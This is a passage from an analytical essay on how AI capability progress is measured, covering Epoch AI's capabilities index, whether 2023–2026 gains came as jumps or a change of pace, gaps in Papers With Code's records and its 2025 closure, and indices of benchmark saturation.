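Epoch AI gives two benchmarks the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so raising a score from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 13 more ECI points. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so the same improvement takes about 35 points. The table shows the expected scores if capability rose by exactly 14 points every year.

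| Year | Capability | ARC-AGI | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 0.0% | 3% |
| 2 | 117 | 0.3% | 9% |
| 3 | 131 | 5% | 24% |
| 4 | 145 | 48% | 49% |
| 5 | 159 | 95% | 75% |
| 6 | 173 | 99.7% | 90% |

On ARC-AGI, scores barely change for two years, rise slightly in the third, climb steeply in the fourth and fifth, and then level off. The gain in year 4 is about ten times the gain in year 3 and, by the measure AI Impacts uses, almost nine years ahead of trend. Years 4 and 5 account for 90 per cent of the total gain. If the data ended in year 4, the curve would resemble Ott and colleagues' late burst, even though capability grew at a steady pace throughout. The same progress produces a much gentler curve on WeirdML.

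The ARC-AGI record rises by 2.9 every year in log-odds, the scale Erdil and Sevilla used, because the log-odds function is the inverse of Epoch's S-curve.

Results on OTIS Mock AIME show the same pattern in real models.

| Model | ECI | OTIS Mock AIME score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 120 | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | 7% |
| o1 (medium) | 141 | 73% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150 | 87% |

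The three gains in ECI are similar, but the score rises by 4 points, then 66, then 14. Epoch assumed an S-curve when it estimated the ECI, so these results do not independently test that curve. Individual models can also score far from the curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 both have an ECI of about 136, but they scored 22 and 51 per cent on these problems. A jump on a mathematics benchmark may therefore reflect a real advance in mathematics that the single scale only partly captures.

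The general pattern does not depend on the exact curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that levels off at 0 and 100 per cent, and it fitted the data about as well. With that shape, steady growth would still produce a flat stretch, a rise and a plateau.

A jump on a single benchmark can still be real. If general capability had jumped in year 4, the ARC-AGI score would also have shot up. To tell a real jump from an illusory one, a researcher can compare the gains on several benchmarks, including some with gentler slopes or different difficulties, with what the fitted curves predict. A real jump in general capability should produce larger gains than predicted on most of them.

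### How soon a speed-up would show

With a long series, researchers can also look for changes in the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues tested this with simulated data, in which they knew when progress had sped up. In a typical version, 600 models appear evenly between 2020 and 2030. Their capability rises by a fixed amount each year until 2027, then twice as fast, while the difficulty of new benchmarks keeps rising at the old rate. Each model has results on a random quarter of the 30 benchmarks.

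The researchers fitted the S-curve model to the invented scores, then fitted a line with one bend to the leading models' capabilities. The position of the bend was set automatically by the program. The researchers counted a speed-up as detected if the slope after the bend was a large enough multiple of the slope before it.

Detection took two to three months with moderate noise and all models accelerating. It was 27 per cent faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. Noise mattered far more. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. A fourfold speed-up was only slightly easier to detect than a doubling.

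However, the method raises many false alarms. When the invented data contained no speed-up, the method still detected one 38 per cent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 per cent depending on the noise and the length of the series. If the chance that progress had really doubled in speed were 10 per cent, and the method never missed a real doubling, a false alarm rate of 38 per cent would mean that only 23 per cent of alarms were correct. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible speed-ups for further study, not as proof.

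Real data are also messier than the simulation, which gives each model a single true capability and makes benchmarks harder at a constant rate. Real benchmark designers may respond to faster progress by making harder tests sooner. Assuming a single bend is another simplification. Epoch AI notes that a real acceleration might build up gradually. Two changes of pace, or a speed-up followed by a slowdown, would not fit a line with one bend either.

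The tests cover lasting changes of pace, so they give no detection rate for a one-off jump in level. Soon after such a jump, a line that can change slope but cannot jump would probably show it as a steeper slope.

### What a single number leaves out

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that capability clearly has more than one dimension. Claude models did better than their overall scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, a geography test that uses images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. The single number still works fairly well for benchmarks with plenty of data, accounting for an average of 81 per cent of the variation on those with more than 40 scores.

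A count of jumps based on the ECI could miss a large advance in one skill, because the index averages across skills. A model that improves sharply only in programming may barely raise the ECI. The index could also exaggerate a narrow advance if the model was tested mostly on benchmarks it is good at. Epoch publishes separate indexes for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity, which should help show where an advance occurred, but each uses fewer results than a general index could.

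The choice of benchmarks affects the index too. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, even though the questions are the same. When Ho and colleagues repeated their analysis 100 times with random sets of benchmarks left out, the yearly gain was between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95 per cent of cases, compared with 0.55 in the main analysis. The average trend is therefore fairly stable, but this doesn't show that the steps for individual models are stable too.

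The researchers also checked whether developers had tuned their models to popular tests by comparing benchmarks on which major developers had published results with those on which they had not. Models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, equal to two or three months of progress, but the difference could have been due to chance.

The index also covers only models released in 2023 or later, because Epoch AI has too few results for earlier ones. It includes many older benchmarks but has no scores for AlexNet, GPT-3 or PaLM. It therefore can't be used to check whether the bursts on Papers With Code or the jumps on BIG-bench were part of a sudden rise in general capability.

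### Whether every point is the same size

Counting jumps requires a scale on which gains are comparable. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, argues that most benchmarks do not provide one. They mix different tasks and may include many at one level of difficulty and few at another, so ten points early on may represent a very different amount of progress from ten points later. If a model suddenly solves 60 more of FrontierMath's 300 problems, it may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one trick that works on 60 similar problems.

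Lizka tentatively doubts that combining benchmarks solves this. Benchmark designers tend to make similar choices, so 20 benchmarks that show the same trend may provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, applies the objection to the ECI. He compares it to IQ, where the distances between scores come from the statistical model used to calculate them. In the three-model example, B's gain over A and C's gain over B were equal because of the S-curve. With a straight ramp of the same slope for both tests, C's gain would be a third larger than B's, at 40 points compared with 30.

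Lewis considers this problem fairly minor, since another reasonable curve would change the details but leave the overall picture much the same. He is more worried by the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape and differs only in position and steepness. Epoch's method needs this assumption to separate changes in the models from changes in the tests. Suppose AI progress is slowing, but new benchmarks cover increasingly narrow ranges of ability. Scores on each new benchmark could still rise quickly, and progress could look steady. The S-curve model can distinguish this from real steady progress only if its assumption about the curves is right. Without that assumption, the results can rank models but can't determine the distances between them.

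Epoch AI is more optimistic in its general guidance on the index. It agrees that the zero point and unit size are arbitrary and that an ECI value means nothing by itself. But it describes the scale as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and a steeper slope means faster progress. This does not answer Lewis, because he disputes the assumption that makes the scale linear.

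A stronger defence of the index would be that it predicts something measured in real units. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. They fitted the relationship on about 60 per cent of the models and tested it on the rest. The scores accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 per cent for single benchmarks with enough data. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. Epoch has since added METR's time horizons to the ECI's inputs, so the two measures are now less independent.

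Even a perfect match would not determine how large a step is, because a straight line on the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. Doubling the time horizon from one hour to two counts the same on the ECI as doubling it from eight hours to sixteen, although the second increase is eight times as large in hours. Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to the time horizon, the advance from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would be larger than all previous AI progress combined.

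## Jump or change of pace: what Epoch's data show for 2023 to 2026

Epoch AI found, from scores running to December 2025, that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year up to April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that. It later put the recent pace at 14 points a year, using data from September 2026. This lasting increase in the yearly gain is a change of pace. The score could also have jumped, but the first analysis could not have found a jump.

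### A bend in April 2024

The published index starts in 2023. To get a longer series, Epoch AI relaxed its rule on how many benchmark scores a model needs and added models back to December 2021. This gave 149 models, 17 of which set a record. Epoch then fitted a line with one bend to the records. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest squared errors. The slope was 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 after it.

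A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has extra parameters. Epoch therefore compared the two using AIC and BIC, standard measures that penalize those parameters. The bent line scored better on both, though not overwhelmingly. If the two lines were considered equally likely beforehand, the BIC difference implies odds of 5.7 to 1 for the bent line. When Epoch drew 2,000 random resamples of the record points, the bent line scored better in 90 per cent of them on AIC and about 80 per cent on BIC.

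The estimated date of 8 April is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The speed-up could be anything from 1.3 to 3.1 times. Epoch AI also urges caution about the scores from before 2023, although leaving them out does not change its conclusions much.

Epoch links the speed-up to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and to heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. But OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated bend and outside its interval.

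The method may explain part of the mismatch. Epoch required the two halves of the line to meet, so the line could bend but not jump. If the record did jump, the fit could only show it as extra slope. Epoch's later analysis, described below, fits separate lines to reasoning models and to other models. Extended backwards, the reasoning line crosses the other in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed, so requiring the two lines to meet would tend to put the bend too early.

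One record in the data may have had the same effect. The first analysis lists Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro once, with a score of 132.3 and a date of May 2024. The September 2026 table lists two versions of the model, one from May at 127.2 and one from September at 132.7. When the September version came out, o1-mini had already scored 136.6. If the later table is right, the first analysis dated the September version's score to May and so counted a record that the model never set.

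### Eight curves and four measures

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published in April 2026, Epoch AI allowed for a jump as well as a bend and judged each curve by how well it predicted later data. It used four measures of capability:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon at a success rate of 50 per cent
- a mathematics index, built from individual questions in MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and the MathArena collection
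- an index built in a similar way from WeirdML V2, a version of the machine-learning test mentioned above

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, t is the time in years since the first result.

| Curve | Formula | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate straight lines | A jump, a change of pace or both with reasoning models |
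| Piecewise line | Straight, or with one bend | At most one change of pace, at a date the program chooses |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | A pace that keeps rising, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A pace that rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | A pace that rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | A pace that rises by the same percentage each year |
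| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | A pace that rises without limit as a certain date approaches |

The release schedule can distort a trend, because a developer that releases more models seems to progress faster. Epoch therefore prepared four versions of the data. The first contained only the models that set records, and the second contained the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third gave the current record for every day, and the fourth drew a straight line from each record to the next. The main conclusions held in all four.

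For the ECI, the program started with only the results up to June 2024. It fitted the curves, predicted the later scores, then added one more result and repeated the process. Starting points for the other measures ranged from January 2024 for the time horizons to January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch chose in advance to rank the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the following six months.

Epoch then checked how fragile each ranking was by dropping one release, or a tenth of the days, at a time. Any curve that beat the top-ranked one in at least 5 per cent of these trials stayed on the list of best performers. Epoch calls this an approximate technique, not a formal test.

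The reasoning split did best on the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index, where it showed a one-off jump and then a slope two to three times as steep as for other models. A single straight line did best on WeirdML.

Predicting unseen scores is harder than fitting known ones, but Epoch drew the separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models in 2026, already knowing that reasoning models mattered. A forecaster in June 2024 had no reasoning models to fit a line to. The test is good evidence that the split describes what happened, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted it.

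The three measures that sped up also overlap. FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME feed into both the ECI and the mathematics index, so progress on these problems counts twice. The speed-up in three of the four measures is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the three were independent.

### Why no single curve wins

Several other accelerating curves also predicted individual measures well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. Two years of data can be too little to distinguish steady growth from accelerating growth. Suppose, as an invented example, that an index stands at 137 in September 2024. It could rise by 14 points a year, or it could follow the quadratic 137 + 12t + t², with t in years, which starts more slowly and speeds up. Both paths reach 165 in September 2026 and never differ by more than one point before then.

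| Date | Straight line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 137 | 137 |
| September 2025 | 151 | 150 |
| September 2026 | 165 | 165 |
| September 2029 | 207 | 222 |

Over the first two years the curves are never more than a point apart, while the 90 per cent interval for a leading model's score often extends two or three points either side. Three years later the curves are 15 points apart, which is about a year of progress on the straight line.

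The cause is also hard to isolate because, within the same few months, developers began using more computing power when models answer questions, relied more on reinforcement learning and had models write out their reasoning. Epoch labels all these changes "reasoning" and acknowledges that the division is not clean.

The speed-up may not extend much beyond mathematics and programming, where the three accelerating measures are concentrated. Developers have worked hard on both fields, and both suit reinforcement learning because a computer can easily check whether a final answer or a program is right. Progress may have been slower in work where a computer can't check the answer.

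WeirdML complicates this explanation because it is also a programming test. Epoch suggests that it showed no speed-up because its conditions are unusual. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on working that way. If so, the gains depend on the working conditions as well as the subject. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a real change.

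### How much was the jump?

Epoch AI updated the two-line analysis with ECI data from 1 September 2026. Record scores among reasoning models rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 among other models. Epoch fitted the line for reasoning models to 13 models and the other line to 10.

These lines separate the jump from the change of pace. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the old line at about 132.6. The jump was 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the old pace. By 9 June 2026, the reasoning line had reached 162.0, while the old line would have reached about 143.7 had it continued. The original jump accounts for about a quarter of this 18-point gap, and the steeper slope accounts for the rest.

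This division depends heavily on the score of one early model, GPT-4, which was released in March 2023 and scored 126.2. Claude 3 Opus took the record almost a year later with 126.5. The best non-reasoning models gained 11 points in the following year, ending with GPT-4.5 at 137.6. So the average of 6 points a year combines a nearly flat year with one almost as fast as the reasoning trend. On this reading, progress sped up in early 2024, before reasoning models were released, and those models then brought a jump and a smaller increase in pace.

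Counting from the end of a flat period makes later growth look faster, though, and the flat period may not be real. GPT-4's 90 per cent interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and its June 2023 version scored only 121.9. If 121.9 is closer to GPT-4's true level in March, the record rose by more than 4 points in the first year.

There is also no later non-reasoning trend to compare with, because Epoch treats every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. Epoch does this for simplicity, but the label is a poor fit for some of these models, such as GPT-4.1.

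### Seventeen record steps

We can also count record steps directly in the September 2026 data. This table uses the best model from each release day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because their scores are fixed to set the scale.

| Release date | Model | ECI | 90% interval | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 | – |
| Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 | 0.3 |
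| Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | 123.0–128.8 | 1.1 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 | 1.2 |
| Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | – | 1.2 |
| Sep 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 | 6.6 |
| Dec 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | 6.0 |
| Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 | 2.0 |
| Apr 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 | 2.4 |
| Jun 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 146.0–151.3 | 0.5 |
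| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | – | 2.5 |
| Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 148.9–152.5 | 0.3 |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 | 2.8 |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 | 2.0 |
| Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 | 1.2 |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 | 2.3 |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 3.2 |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 0.8 |

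The two largest steps, to o1-mini and then to o1, make up 35 per cent of the total gain of 36.3 points. No later step is much more than half their size. On five days, a developer released two models that both beat the old record. Counting the weaker one as a separate record gives 22 steps instead of 17. The two largest steps are then those to o1-preview and o1, which make up 33 per cent of the gain.

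The two largest of the 17 steps account for a third of all progress, which is no more uneven than chance would produce. If a stick is broken at random into 17 pieces, the two longest make up 35 per cent of its length on average. The two largest steps are also consecutive, which would happen about 12 per cent of the time if the steps came in random order. Their sizes and order alone are not strong evidence of a jump. The better evidence is that they came with a new kind of model and that the record never fell back to the old trend.

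They are also the only two steps in the table that clearly exceed the uncertainty in the scores. The interval for o1-mini is entirely above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130, and the interval for o1 is entirely above o1-mini's interval. For each of the other 15 steps, the old and new records could plausibly be equal. The size of any one of these steps is uncertain, but not all 15 are doubtful, because the scores of models that took the same tests share some of their errors.

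The jump is modest when measured in years ahead of trend. The record rose by 3 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and at that rate o1-mini was two years ahead. At the rate of 8.3 points a year from Epoch's first analysis, it was about seven months ahead. By December 2024, o1 had extended the lead to between one and nearly four years, depending on the rate used. That is still far below the ten years that AI Impacts required for a moderate jump in its history of technology.

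The longer series behind that first analysis contains larger steps. The record rose by 7.2 points from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but this took a year, so it was roughly in line with the trend. A few weeks before GPT-3.5's date in that series, Microsoft and NVIDIA's Megatron-Turing NLG held the record with 110.0, which GPT-3.5 beat by 8.7 points. That might be the largest jump of all, but it might not be a real jump, because the interval for Megatron-Turing NLG runs from 93.9 to 127.2, which includes GPT-3.5's score of 118.6.

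Small steps can also appear or disappear when Epoch updates the index. In Epoch AI's mid-2026 table, Claude Fable 5 set no record because its score of 161.0 was just below GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.3. By September, Claude Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead. Epoch had kept changing the mix of tests in the meantime, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) lists seven new benchmarks that feed into the index.

Since 2024, progress has come in frequent, mostly small steps. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the index changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and that a model typically stayed on top for about seven weeks. GPT-4 held the lead longest, for about a year, and o1 second longest, for a little over three months.

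### Leaps on single tests in 2026

While the index rose in small steps, scores on some individual tests rose sharply. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments, all of which people can solve. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any leading model at the test's release in March, at 0.50 per cent. In July, the foundation measured 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in September.

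The last figure comes from the foundation's Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and the foundation treats this one as the fair basis for comparing models. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a second harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's context. A record curve that mixed the two harnesses would show a 37-point step even though the model had not changed.

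On the ECI, progress over the same period was ordinary. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166, two points more than Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to earlier models, gives 165.3 for Astra's release date, 3 September, with a 90 per cent range from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra was therefore less than a point above the trend, or a few weeks ahead of it.

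Steady general progress can produce a steep rise on one test, but it may not explain the rise on ARC-AGI-3. From Claude Opus 4.6 to GPT-6 Astra, the ECI rose by about 11 points. If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as the first ARC-AGI benchmark, a gain of that size would have lifted the score from 0.5 to about 5 per cent. Reaching 62.7 per cent would take a slope about two and a half times as steep. ARC-AGI-3 may have a slope that steep, or the models may have gained a skill that few other benchmarks in the index require. Gaining such a skill would be a real jump, but a narrow one that would mostly not show up in the index.

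Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier of that set of mathematics problems, rose about as dramatically, but the problems changed during that time. In July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent on the original 50 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) introduced a corrected set of 43 in June 2026, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the new set in September and that Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

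A model gets no credit for a correct answer if the answer key is wrong, so the corrections probably raised scores somewhat, but they cannot account for most of the rise. If Tier 4 had the same share of faulty problems as the whole collection, the best model of July 2025 would have had a corrected score of only about half, even if it had solved every faulty problem. The rise also took 14 months, during which the ECI record went up by about 18 points, so much of it may reflect general progress on a test with a steep curve.

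Mathematics seems to have improved a little faster than other areas. Lee reports a record 170 for GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's separate mathematics index. Astra scored 164 on the software engineering index, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. Astra would therefore count as an ordinary step on the general index, a larger step on the mathematics index, and no new record on the software engineering index.

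Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since moved to the top of the ECI. Zvi puts them level in *AI #195*, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter, so whichever came out second can't have raised the record by much. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried both and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

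## Which results and abilities the collections leave out

All of these counts rely on results that somebody noticed and entered in a table. Many results were never entered, and the largest collection stopped growing in 2025. Some abilities have no benchmark, so even a complete record of published scores could not show a jump in them.

### How many records Papers With Code missed

Ott and colleagues tested how complete Papers With Code was. They picked 20 of its datasets at random, ten in language and ten in vision, and used Google Scholar to find the 7,595 papers that had introduced or cited one of them. They read a random sample of 365 citing papers, looking for results that had set a record at the time. Only 14 had one, since most people who cite a dataset don't report a score on it.

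record papers expected = 14/365 × 7,595 ≈ 291

Papers With Code listed record results from 95 papers on the same datasets, which is 33 per cent of 291.

It isn't entirely clear which papers the 14 include. The team described looking for records that the site did not already have, but the calculation treats the 14 as all the record-setting papers in the sample, whether or not the site listed them. If the 14 were only the missing ones, the total would be 291 + 95, or 386, and the site would have covered 25 per cent.

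Sampling error adds more uncertainty than this. The team chose a sample of 365 to get a margin of error of five percentage points, but that margin applies to a share near one half and is larger than the 3.8 per cent they were estimating. For 14 papers out of 365, a standard 95 per cent interval runs from 2.3 to 6.3 per cent. That implies about 175 to 480 record papers, so the site's coverage could have been anywhere from 20 to 54 per cent.

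The estimate may also depend more on heavily cited datasets. The team drew its sample from one combined pool, so a dataset with 3,000 citations counted ten times as much as one with 300. A sample with 14 record papers is too small to show whether the site covered famous datasets better or worse than obscure ones.

Even so, the gap is large. The 95 listed papers average fewer than five per dataset, while 291 papers would average about 15. A benchmark that appears to have had five records may have had three times as many.

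Ott and colleagues thought this coverage was good enough for studying many benchmarks together. They cite a study by Koch and colleagues, who found that the site covered the literature well, though it somewhat favoured recent work, and that most of the papers it missed had few citations. This suggests that the site included most of the famous results. But a paper with few citations can still report a record result, especially on a benchmark that few people use.

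*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) shows some of the ways records go missing. It presents a leaderboard for one field, machine learning on networks of linked items. A program fills the leaderboard by reading the source files of papers on the preprint server arXiv. Only about 80 per cent of the papers from three major conferences between 2022 and 2024 are on arXiv, so the program misses the rest. It can also put results from different test procedures on the same leaderboard. The project has rules to prevent this, but even people often find it hard to decide whether two results are comparable.

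Researchers themselves lose track of records. Many papers that test new methods on the Cornell dataset compare them with a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network. In 57.3 per cent of the papers with Cornell results, the best known score for such a network is higher than the score of every more elaborate method in the paper. Beating the scores in one of these papers therefore does not necessarily set a record.

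### Benchmarks that never caught on

Only 51 per cent of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates. Missing papers probably explain part of this, but Ott and colleagues believe that many benchmarks really did fail to attract users.

Papers use a small share of datasets far more often than the rest. Among language datasets with their first results in 2018, the most popular 22 per cent appeared in as many papers as the other 78 per cent. Across all years, the top 10 per cent of language datasets and the top 5 per cent of vision datasets each appeared in as many papers as the rest of the datasets in their field.

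Ott and colleagues compared 20 heavily used datasets from 2018 with 20 that had hardly been used.

| | Heavily used | Hardly used |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of papers with results | 14 | 2 |
| Median number of task types | 2 | 1 |
| Had its own leaderboard | 35% | 0% |
| First or last author at a top company or university | 50% | 20% |

The record curves that are long enough to study come disproportionately from well-publicised benchmarks with well-known creators. Progress on these may not be typical, because popular benchmarks attract more attempts and researchers may choose a benchmark because they can already see how to improve the score. A test so hard that the first few teams made no progress and gave up would have too few results to appear in most of the counts.

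### The closure of Papers With Code

Papers With Code shut down in July 2025. It had started in 2018 and joined Facebook AI, part of the company now called Meta, in 2019. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) reports that the move to Facebook AI came with assurances that the site would stay a "neutral, open and free resource".

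Users seem to have had no warning. In a forum post, cqsyf dates the first reports to 26 July 2025, when people noticed that the site's address led to its page on GitHub, a code-sharing service. In *Missing dataset after PapersWithCode migration*, Arnaud writes that he could no longer find datasets he had uploaded to the site. Nobody had notified him, and he found no announcement explaining what would happen to them, though he said he might have missed one. CodeSOTA's *Papers With Code alternative* (2026) attributes the decision to Meta. By April 2026, the old address led to a page of trending papers on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

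A copy of the data survives in Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive*, which contains five datasets: about 576,000 papers with their abstracts, 300,000 links between papers and code, 15,000 dataset descriptions, 8,730 methods and 2,250 entries of benchmark results. Papers With Code arranged its results by task, so one results entry can hold many benchmarks. According to Hugging Face, the files date from the end of July and come from the site's public data on GitHub. The cleaned-up version that Ott and colleagues made in 2022 is also still available from a separate repository.

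López-Moreno and colleagues consider the loss only partly recoverable. They mainly want to check published results, which requires working links between papers and independent code. The loss matters less for counting jumps, which mostly requires scores and dates. A researcher could still use the archive to repeat the work of Ott and colleagues, or refit Erdil and Sevilla's model to several more years of results.

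Extending the record curves past July 2025 is much harder. Hugging Face announced that it would continue the project, but López-Moreno and colleagues point out that its platform accepts results only from models that are publicly available there and work with its testing software. Papers With Code accepted results from any system. The new rule excludes every model that has led the ECI since 2023, because the developers of those models do not release them for download.

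A closer replacement appeared in May 2026, when an engineer at Hugging Face launched a new site under the old name. After a week, the site had about 3,000 results, according to Niels (2026) in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, compared with the 26,495 that the Vienna group had extracted from the original by August 2021. The new site accepts work published outside arXiv, such as blog posts and code repositories, which matters because many developers now announce models without a paper.

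AI agents read the papers for the new site, and Niels checks the results himself. Posting as nielz_r, he said he had so far covered only important papers that he already knew to hold records. That is a sensible way to show which system is best today, but a record curve must also include earlier record holders, even forgotten ones.

Papers With Code ends in July 2025 and the ECI starts in 2023, so no broad collection runs from the early years of deep learning to the present. Researchers could compare the two over the roughly two and a half years when they overlap, but the ECI covers a much narrower range of systems and tasks.

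### When a benchmark stops separating the best systems

A benchmark can have many recent results and still be of little use for finding jumps. In 2021, Kiela and colleagues, who created the testing platform Dynabench, plotted scores on popular benchmarks against human performance. Plots like this show when AI systems caught up with people. A benchmark can remain informative after that point, because one system may still be clearly better than another when both have passed the human score.

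Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, set human scores aside, partly because many benchmarks have none and partly because researchers measure them inconsistently. They asked instead whether a benchmark still separates the five best models. Their saturation index is

index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ is the best score, s₅ is the fifth best, and SE is the uncertainty in the difference between them:

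SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

Here, n is the number of questions. If the gap between the scores is small compared with the uncertainty, R is close to 0 and the index is close to 1. If the gap is several times the uncertainty, the index is close to 0. Akhtar and colleagues count an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high.

The table applies the formula to three invented benchmarks, each with a gap of four points between the best and fifth-best models.

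| Best score | Fifth-best score | Questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 88% | 900 | 0.77 |
| 92% | 88% | 10,000 | 0.41 |
| 32% | 28% | 900 | 0.89 |

The third benchmark has the highest index even though models still get most of its questions wrong. A better model would have plenty of room to improve, so the benchmark is not saturated in the usual sense. Akhtar and colleagues call this *stagnation*, and their definition of saturation also requires scores to be near the benchmark's ceiling. However, they use the best score so far in place of the ceiling, so the index alone doesn't show whether a benchmark is saturated or stagnant. They note that a stagnant benchmark may start to separate models again after a major change in AI methods.

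This difference is important for a study of jumps. A system that answers 70 per cent of the questions on the third benchmark would produce an obvious jump, but even a perfect system could gain only eight points on the first.

### Is half of all benchmarking worn out?

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks. They found high or very high saturation on 29 of them (48 per cent), including 14 with very high saturation.

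The share depends heavily on one choice in the formula. A statistician would normally divide by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root so that a few enormous tests do not dominate the results. Dividing by n would give the first invented benchmark an index of 0.0003 instead of 0.77. When they tried this on the real data, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18 per cent stayed in the same category out of five. Dividing by n can only lower an index, so at most 29 benchmarks would still count as highly saturated, and probably far fewer. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

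Akhtar and colleagues also tested several explanations for why benchmarks saturate. When they analysed many factors together, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. Age may matter because developers have had more time to tune their systems to older tests. Before accounting for other factors, the difference by age was modest. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9 per cent were saturated, compared with 54.5 per cent of those more than five years old, and the overall trend with age was not statistically significant.

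The effect of size is partly built into the index. In the table above, increasing the number of questions from 900 to 10,000 lowers the index from 0.77 to 0.41 with the same scores. The advice to write longer tests is sound, because more questions make it easier to tell whether a small difference is real, but the correlation isn't independent evidence for that advice.

Several other supposed protections against saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks that require a written answer were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Benchmarks in several languages seemed less saturated than those only in English, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts were somewhat less saturated than others of a similar age. Akhtar and colleagues reject the idea that keeping test questions private slows saturation, but their four private benchmarks, compared with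 56 public ones, are too few to rule out even a substantial benefit.

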